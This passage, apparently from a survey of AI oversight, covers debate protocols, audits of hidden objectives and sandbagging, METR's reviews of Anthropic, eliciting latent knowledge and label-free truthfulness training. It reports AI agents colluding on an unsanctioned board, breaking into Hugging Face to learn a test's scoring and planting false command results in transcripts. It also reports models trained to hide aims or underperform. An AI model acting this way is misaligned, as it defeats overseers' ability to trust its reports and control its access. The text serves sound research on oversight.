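Irving and colleagues' 2018 result also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. A dishonest opponent can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument split into so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose naturally in debate experiments.

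Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from prime numbers. A mathematician can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't produce the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which builds on the same idea, is quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody has published a fast way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer if it is the product of two large random primes.

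Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent has run the Miller–Rabin test and knows that at least one range does, but has to guess which. The debater then splits the range the opponent chose into ten smaller ones, and so on.

The smaller factor has about 300 digits, so the debaters need about 300 rounds to narrow the search to a single number. An opponent who guesses will find the factor about once in 10³⁰⁰ debates. In almost every debate, the judge does one division, correctly concludes that the chosen number isn't a factor, and declares the dishonest debater the winner.

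Three of the four conditions for catching an error are met. Arithmetic covers the claim, the opponent is looking for an error, and the judge could quickly confirm a factor. But the opponent can't reach the right part of the record. If the rules allowed it, the opponent could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test instead of a factor. An opponent who only has an expert's hunch that an argument is wrong may have nothing similar to show.

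### Putting probabilities on claims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is that the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. In *prover-estimator debate*, one AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely it thinks "yes" is to be the right answer.
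2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities produces a set of trial answers. The prover gains if they support what it said in step 2, and loses if they contradict it.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
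6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

In these rounds, the prover gains what the estimator loses. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who catches the estimator in an error can make up for earlier losses. The prover also gets a reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

In the factoring example, the estimator can assign 100% probability to the claims that the number is not prime and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor, and 90% to each claim that a particular range does not contain it. Suppose the prover picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and someone checks the range directly. The prover gains 0.1 if the factor is not there, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and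 to do better it would have to know where the factor is.

However, an estimator could treat a correct argument the same way if the argument needs all ten of its claims to be true. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest prover's success only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If an argument needs all *q* of its claims to be true, ρ is *q*. In the factoring example, ten claims that are each 90% likely lead to a conclusion that is certainly false.

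A majority can be much more stable. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, at least a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong for the majority to change. Here ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies.

An honest prover that has only unstable arguments may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and use debate for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

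For false answers, some estimator can provably keep the prover's average gain low with not much more computing power than the prover has. But the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims per round, and for ten claims that factor is about a billion. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct the estimator, which nobody could do in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. Since the guarantee is an average over many questions, some false answers may still succeed.

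An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three other researchers found the error, corrected it and became co-authors.

### Checking claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by those three researchers and Brown-Cohen, presents a simpler protocol. The first debater again splits a claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument depends too much on a few of them, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a smaller claim at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that claim.

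Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of published papers support a statistical assumption, when a majority does not. Then at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supportive must be wrong or misdescribed, so checking one listed paper at random exposes the falsehood at least one time in four. If the debater claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and the chance of picking it is 1 in 50, so the opponent can reject the argument as too sensitive to a single error.

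When the claims have several levels, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, and repeating the debate about 190 times would catch a false answer 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 smaller claims under it, checking everything would take almost a million human judgments.

This guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. The opponent also doesn't have to know which claims are false, so it works more like an auditor drawing a random sample than a lawyer looking for a mistake.

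But a truthful debater loses if its best argument is that 50 out of 99 papers support its position. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and observing the answers. The number of questions needed still grows in proportion to ρ^*d*.

Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a person questioning a single AI system. Their example is a conference organiser checking an AI-written schedule for conflicts against fixed records of when speakers and rooms are available. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. If the AI chooses which sessions to show, that chance could be zero. If the organiser checks one of *J* requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails at least 1/*J* of the time.

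If a schedule violated only one of 200 requirements, the organiser would need 598 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the violation, and would do better to check all 200 in order. If faulty schedules always violated at least 20 requirements, 29 random checks would be enough for the same chance.

People also make mistakes when they check. Suppose there is a 99% chance at each check that the AI supplies the right records and the organiser reads them correctly. The 29 checks are still enough to catch a bad schedule, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a good one is only 0.99²⁹, or about 75%, because a single failed check leads to rejection. Adding checks therefore improves protection against false claims but increases the risk of rejecting true ones.

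### Correct verdicts that mislead

A debater may also influence the judge's beliefs about something other than the question being debated. In Holland and colleagues' example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can correctly show that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict but may also form an opinion about who is to blame, a question nobody has debated.

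Their theorem covers a slightly different case. In doubly-efficient debate, a debater's stated probabilities only have to be accurate to within the allowed error, so the debater can raise or lower each one slightly to signal something about a hidden fact. With *K* = 1, a bias below 1/2,400 per step hardly changes the debater's chance of winning. In their bound, the amount of information grows with the number of steps and the square of the bias, so a debater with four times as many steps can send the same signal with half the bias.

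Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a series of statements that all lean the same way. This would catch smaller biases but give the judge more work. It would not stop the debater in the bridge example, who says only true things.

### What each result uses as its record

| Result | Record | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Facts that the parties can prove | Nobody can prove a falsehood, and either the judge is sophisticated and well informed or the parties are sufficiently opposed |
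| Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk | None | The speaker's interests are close to the listener's |
| Lipman and Seppi | Partial evidence | Some party can refute each false claim that another would want to make |
| Irving and colleagues' 2018 argument | The judge's own check of the last step | The judge gets that step right, and the debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Answers from people or another source | These answers define what is correct, and a debater can write out the whole argument |
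| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Human judgment of the final small claim | The judgment defines what is correct, and an honest prover has a stable argument |
| Li and colleagues | Human judgment of a randomly chosen small claim | The same, and people can confirm that the small claims would settle the large one |
| Lechner and colleagues | The verdicts of a judge whose standards define the right answers | Very few of the verdicts are wrong |
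| Zhang and colleagues | In the schedule example, fixed records of speakers and rooms | Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim |

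## Outside audits of AI models and of their developers' safety claims

In the debate theorems, the judge can always check something, even if it is only one small step. But when an AI developer claims that its models are safe enough to use, most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers, including the training data, logs of what the models have done, internal reports, and the models' *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model behaves. An outside evaluator can act as the challenger but usually sees only what the developer provides. The judge, who may be a regulator, a customer or a member of the public, normally sees even less.

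### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim, then asked four teams to find it.

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a chatbot on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the errors. The chatbot also exploited errors it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of giving answers that reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

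Four teams tried to find the model's hidden aim without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all of them found the aim. They searched the data, tested the model's behaviour, and used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that identify patterns in a model's internal activity that match recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers. This method can reveal odd habits, but the team did not find the aim behind them.

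The result fits the idea that access matters, but only four teams took part. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team without access was still one in four. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which of the two they needed.

The training data were unusually helpful too, because they included documents describing the errors in plain English. A real model might pick up an unwanted aim from millions of ordinary examples, none of which mentions it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent audit them with different sets of tools. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, which suggests that the kind of training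 data matters. The agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model, although tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped.

Access to a model's weights may not be enough for an audit, even by a skilled team. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could have. A second team could examine the models' internals and even train them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. A lawyer with access to a law library can read the cases in it, but researchers have only begun to learn how to interpret a model's weights.

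### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times with different levels of access. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 mainly by sending it tasks. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had shared a little extra evidence that supported this conclusion.

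Access to a company's documents can expose other kinds of error. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anyone with the survey responses could confirm this as easily as a court can confirm that a cited case doesn't exist.

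METR's larger objection was that the survey would have shown little even if Anthropic had counted correctly, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined for METR Anthropic's broader claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's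 safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capability has to be checked again for every stronger model. It also needs tests that can find a model's limits, and METR's June tests had not found the limits of Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

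The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Reading them led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers could not show this evidence to the public, so readers have to trust their description of it.

### More access, less published evidence

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

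Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

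The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so someone checking for false statements would have found nothing wrong. But it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. The omission matters because people use such estimates to decide when to take precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

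### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

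About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a technology company's blog, describes the two sources behind these findings. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its raw reasoning. OpenAI also arranged conversations with staff.

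The investigators could not see everything that bore on the incident:

- They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI chose the dates, although its agents had used such boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.
- Some of the agents' communication during the attack was missing from the data.
- They could not question the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.
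- Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

The transcripts were not wholly reliable either, because agents had planted false command results in more than 7% of them, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). The false results the investigators saw were easy to notice, and they found no sign that agents had altered the underlying source of the transcripts. Horizon's accounts were wrong because of software bugs, but here the systems under investigation had tampered with the record.

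To read every transcript in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day, and some transcripts covered several days of an agent's work. They therefore relied heavily on AI to read them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for roughly 5% of the activity they were investigating, and acknowledged that they could not rule out its having lied to them. They tried to check the most important claims by hand.

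OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice. Greenblatt later wrote that the team got a much more complete dataset only for the last visit, and that it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. They hadn't known about the false command results until then. An investigation that ended after two days would have missed those results, and its readers would have had no way to detect the omission.

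METR had already called for broader access. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Those researchers would need to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

Preparing records for an outsider can also expose gaps in a company's own search, even before the outsider reads them. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and announced in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude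 review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no others as serious.

### An evaluator who needs an invitation

METR needs a developer's permission to see almost anything that isn't public, whereas the bank that exposed the invented cases in the New York foreclosure appeal could check them without the borrower's permission. METR will probably want to be invited again, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism. But it also has reasons to be thorough, since an evaluator that approved a model shortly before a disaster would lose much of its credibility.

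Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and METR has only about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic. METR refuses cash from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges counts as payment. OpenAI covered the model time used in the OpenAI investigation, which METR valued at about $400,000. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accounting firm with such ties would normally have to turn down the audit.

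METR's reviews have been fairly blunt, which counts against the idea that it simply protects the companies it reviews. But in all three of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described above, METR criticised the evidence and agreed with the overall conclusion. We would expect this if the risk really was low, but also if an evaluator felt free to criticise a company's reasoning but hesitated to call its models dangerous. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic and given the same private files, could help show which explanation is right.

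Anthropic has since changed some of its terms. For the October misalignment review, it could block publication or redact any of the text, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Under a newer agreement, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as saying it cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

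These terms make it harder for Anthropic to suppress an unwelcome finding, but Gyges's objection that the company could end the arrangement still applies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

A state that sues a developer is in a stronger position. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. California's lawyers also gain if they show that OpenAI's account is false, and they don't need OpenAI to invite them back.

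But lawyers look for evidence that helps win the case, which may not include the evidence that best predicts the next accident. Courts can also keep trade secrets out of the public file. A lawsuit of this kind begins only after something has gone wrong, whereas an evaluator inside the company might notice a problem before a model is released. Legally required inspections could give inspectors early access and the power to compel it, if they had the expertise to know what to ask for.

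### Reasons for keeping evidence secret

Developers have real reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Someone with the logs of a successful attack might be able to repeat it. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's November assessment were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sharing such information is a commercial concern, and also a safety concern for anyone who thinks AI development is moving too fast.

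These are mostly reasons for keeping material from the public. They are much weaker reasons for keeping it from a few evaluators who work on the company's premises and have agreed to confidentiality. The same document may be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing. An example of failed monitoring could help an attacker, but it also makes the company look careless, and if the company removes it, readers can't tell which was the reason.

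An evaluator who has seen both versions can at least tell readers how much the missing material matters. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). METR now begins its reports with a statement about redactions. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The November assessment also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

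Anthropic has also had an AI model check a draft risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with an acknowledgment of the conflict of interest. An AI reviewer can read far more than six researchers can, and the company doesn't have to share trade secrets with outsiders. But Anthropic trained this reviewer and chose its instructions, so the result would be more convincing if METR could set the questions and repeat the test with another company's model.

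Redactions could also expire, which would let a later evaluator check whether the first one had described the evidence fairly. Some commercial secrets lose their value within a year or two as competitors catch up, and details of a security weakness become less dangerous once the company has fixed it. The curl team already publishes security reports after resolving the problem.

Even full access won't help an auditor much if the developer's claim is too vague to contradict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI investigation, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A claim like "Our monitoring makes serious harm unlikely" is hard to test. If a company claimed that its monitoring catches at least 95% of a specified kind of sabotage, an evaluator could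 plant 100 examples and count how many the monitoring missed. Five misses would be consistent with the claim, while 15 would be strong evidence against it.

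## Questions that no existing record can settle

An evaluator who plants acts of sabotage knows the right answers in advance. For many other questions nobody has an answer to compare with, and more access to the files wouldn't produce one. The record can be missing for several reasons:

- **The outcome lies in the future.** Nobody can look up whether a drug that went on sale this year will cause cancer in 20 years.
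- **The fact is private to a mind or a model.** In *Mata*, only Steven Schwartz knew when he had begun to suspect that *Varghese* was fake.
- **The event never happened.** If a patient takes a drug and recovers, no file shows whether she would have recovered without it.
- **People disagree about what would count as an answer.** Two economists may accept the same figures on who pays a tax and still disagree about whether it is fair.

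How to resolve a question that no existing record can settle depends on why the records fall short. Waiting will reveal a drug's side effects, but it won't settle whether a tax is fair. A randomised trial can estimate how many patients recover because of a drug, but it can't show whether one particular patient did.

### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, described a version of this problem that he called *inaccessible information*. Suppose a model is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. We can check its predictions by listening to her. The model may have worked out what she is thinking in order to predict her so well. But we can't check a statement about her thoughts, so we can't reward the model for describing them correctly.

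Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it, or if a model that has learned to answer checkable questions also answers questions about that information correctly. A model trained to predict events a day ahead might also predict events a year ahead, but Christiano was unsure whether that would work.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem through the example of people who have machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. They train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check each prediction against the sky, but doing so does not train the model to explain gravity to them.

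Christiano worries that people who can use only checkable facts will lose out to AI systems that use everything they know. His analogy is a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. It would neglect whatever it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to get a model to report information it has when the sensors could mislead us. In a common illustration, an owner can see the diamond in their vault only through a camera. An AI system runs the doors and alarms and predicts the results of its actions. The owner trains part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

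Training could produce a reporter that passes on what the system knows, or one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ in only one of these cases:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter that passes on what the system knows | Reporter that predicts the viewer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm stopped the thief | The diamond | Still there | Still there |
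| The thief took the diamond openly | An empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| The thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | The diamond | Gone | Still there |

Suppose the owner grades 10,000 answers by watching the video. If no thief fooled the camera in any of them, both reporters score 10,000 and the grades can't distinguish them. If thieves fooled it in 100 cases, the owner marks the truthful answer wrong each time, so the truthful reporter scores 9,900. The other still scores 10,000, so training favours the wrong one.

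Adding sensors helps up to a point. A scale under the diamond would expose the photograph trick, but it wouldn't detect a glass copy of the same weight. The problem is hardest when every available measurement would be the same whether or not the diamond was there. A real owner could open the vault and test the stone, but the example stands for questions that nobody can check directly.

### A challenger with nothing to show

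The owner might bring in a second AI system that has all the information the first one has and reward it for exposing thefts. The second system tells the owner about the photograph, and the first denies it. The owner checks the video again and still sees a diamond.

Suppose thieves succeed 10% of the time. If the challenger always alleges theft, the owner learns nothing from an allegation, and the chance of a theft is still 10%. If the challenger alleged theft in 90% of thefts and only 10% of other cases, an allegation would raise the chance to 50%. But to keep false allegations that rare, the owner would have to penalise them, and the cheap-talk problem arises again because the owner can't tell which ones are false.

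The challenger can help if it knows of a test that the owner hasn't thought of. It might suggest switching off the vault's lights, because a photograph lit by its own lamp would stay bright. The owner could then see the result without trusting either system. But a challenger can't help a judge when no test would distinguish the two situations.

Another idea is to ask the two systems the same question without letting them communicate, and reward them for agreeing, in the hope that the truth is the easiest answer to agree on. Christiano mentioned a scheme like this but thought it unlikely to work. Two systems that understand the owner well could also agree by each predicting what the owner would believe.

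### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Survey researchers face a similar difficulty, because they can't look up a person's honest opinion. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks people to give their own answer and to predict what percentage of others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than people predicted.

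*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which is Harrisburg. 80% say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know the answer is no, but expect 80% to say yes because they know how famous Philadelphia is.

Prelec's score has two parts:

- For the answer: ln(*actual share* ÷ *predicted share*), where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.
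- For the prediction: the sum, over all the answers, of *actual share* × ln(*own prediction* ÷ *actual share*). This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

The geometric mean of the predictions is 91.8% for yes and 6.6% for no, which gives these scores:

| Answer | Actual share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
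| No | 20% | +1.11 | 0 | +1.11 |

In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues used the same idea to choose an answer for a whole group. Their "surprisingly popular" rule compares the actual share of each answer with the ordinary average of the predictions for it. Here 20% of people said no and the average prediction was 8%, so the rule correctly picks no, although most people said yes.

Under some strong assumptions, Prelec's scoring makes honesty the best policy for each person if everyone else is honest. There must be many respondents, they must start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is, and each must treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who enjoyed a film should then give a higher estimate of how many fans it has than someone who hated it. People who enjoyed it will think others underestimate how many fans it has, so they expect "I liked it" to be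 surprisingly common.

The guarantee covers honesty only. A person who sincerely believes something false does best by reporting the false belief.

The scoring can't detect a mistake that every respondent shares. If the 20% who know that Harrisburg is the capital don't take part, the remaining respondents all say yes. If they still predict that 95% will say yes, yes is more common than predicted and the rule picks it. If they predict 100%, every score is zero, just as it would be if everyone agreed on a true answer.

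The rule can also fail when experts overestimate how many other people know the answer. Suppose the informed 20% expect only 30% of people to say yes, and everyone else expects 80%. The average prediction is then 70%, but 80% actually say yes, so the rule wrongly picks Philadelphia.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models often learn from similar data, so they are likely to share mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models and tried five ways of combining them, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as guessing.

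On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the surprisingly popular rule did badly, and doing the opposite was right 80% of the time. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on this exam, but the accuracies it lists for individual models range from 8% to 29%. The exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, which probably explains much of the rule's poor performance. The result is still a reason for caution, because people are most likely to need such a rule on questions that models get wrong.

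Some of the models' agreement had nothing to do with facts. When the researchers showed models a random string of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs chose the same letter more often than chance would explain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A model that could cite the relevant statute might have shown that the others were wrong, but voting doesn't take such evidence into account.

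Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three further attempts all supported the original wrong answer in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model. The same happened in two of eight errors by Anthropic's Sonnet.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a better case for consensus. It found that agreement among different models could identify right answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning. The whole panel agreed on a wrong answer in only about 2% of 198 problems, so disagreement is a useful warning sign. Those errors came from shared conventions, such as an assumption about which units to use in a chemistry answer. But the researchers could calculate the 2% only because they had the right answers, and nobody can measure that rate on questions without a record.

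### Truth serum as a training reward

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Prelec's score to train models against sycophancy, the habit of changing an answer to suit the user. They gave a small model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion and sampled 64 responses to each. Each response included an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true." The reward depended only on the 64 responses, so the researchers didn't need the right answers.

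After training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 4% of test questions, down from 23%. Accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the right answers reduced sycophancy by about as much. Accuracy without the user's opinion did not improve, so the training seems to have helped the model keep correct answers it could already produce rather than find new ones.

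The method worked less well on the four other models. Three showed no clear improvement on this test. The fourth, Phi-3, eventually gave the same answer whether or not it saw the user's opinion, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. A model that always answers "true" never changes its answer to match a user's opinion, so the label-free measure rated it as perfect. The researchers needed the right answers to choose an earlier version. Training couldn't correct the problem by itself, because when all 64 responses agree and predict agreement, they all score zero.

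Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that, on true-or-false questions, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe can score as high as an honest group. They rely on the model being mostly honest at the start.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a related method called *peer prediction*, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other answers. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of another participant's answer before and after reading the answer being evaluated. If the probability rises from 20% to 40%, the evaluated answer earns ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.69.

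The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which reduced its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction could still distinguish honest from deceptive answers when the size gap was over 100 times.

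These results are impressive for such a weak overseer, but three of the four participants that supplied the training answers were not told to deceive, so the truth was probably what most answers had in common. If most participants had told the same lie, that lie would also have helped to predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for a participant that deceives alone and leave collusion to further research.

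### Training models to be consistent

A model's answers can also serve as a check on one another. If a model approves two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, at least one approval is wrong, and nobody needs the solution to see that. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) builds a training method on this idea, called internal coherence maximization. In one version, it works like this:

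1. The model labels a set of examples, and software changes labels that contradict each other.
2. The software divides the examples into groups. It trains the model on all but one group, then has the model relabel the group it left out.
3. After doing this for every group, it trains the model on the new labels and starts again.

The labels should gradually become easier to predict from one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on labels from this method has matched training on correct labels when the training set was small.

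*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. A set of answers is coherent if the original model assigns the whole set a high probability, which means the set has a short description given what the model has already learned. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. The method therefore needs no labels for the new task, but still depends on the enormous amount of human text the model learned from.

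But falsehoods can be coherent too. Canavan and colleagues tested several methods that use either no labels or labels from easier tasks. They gave a model one right and one wrong solution to each school mathematics problem. Adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions at random lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

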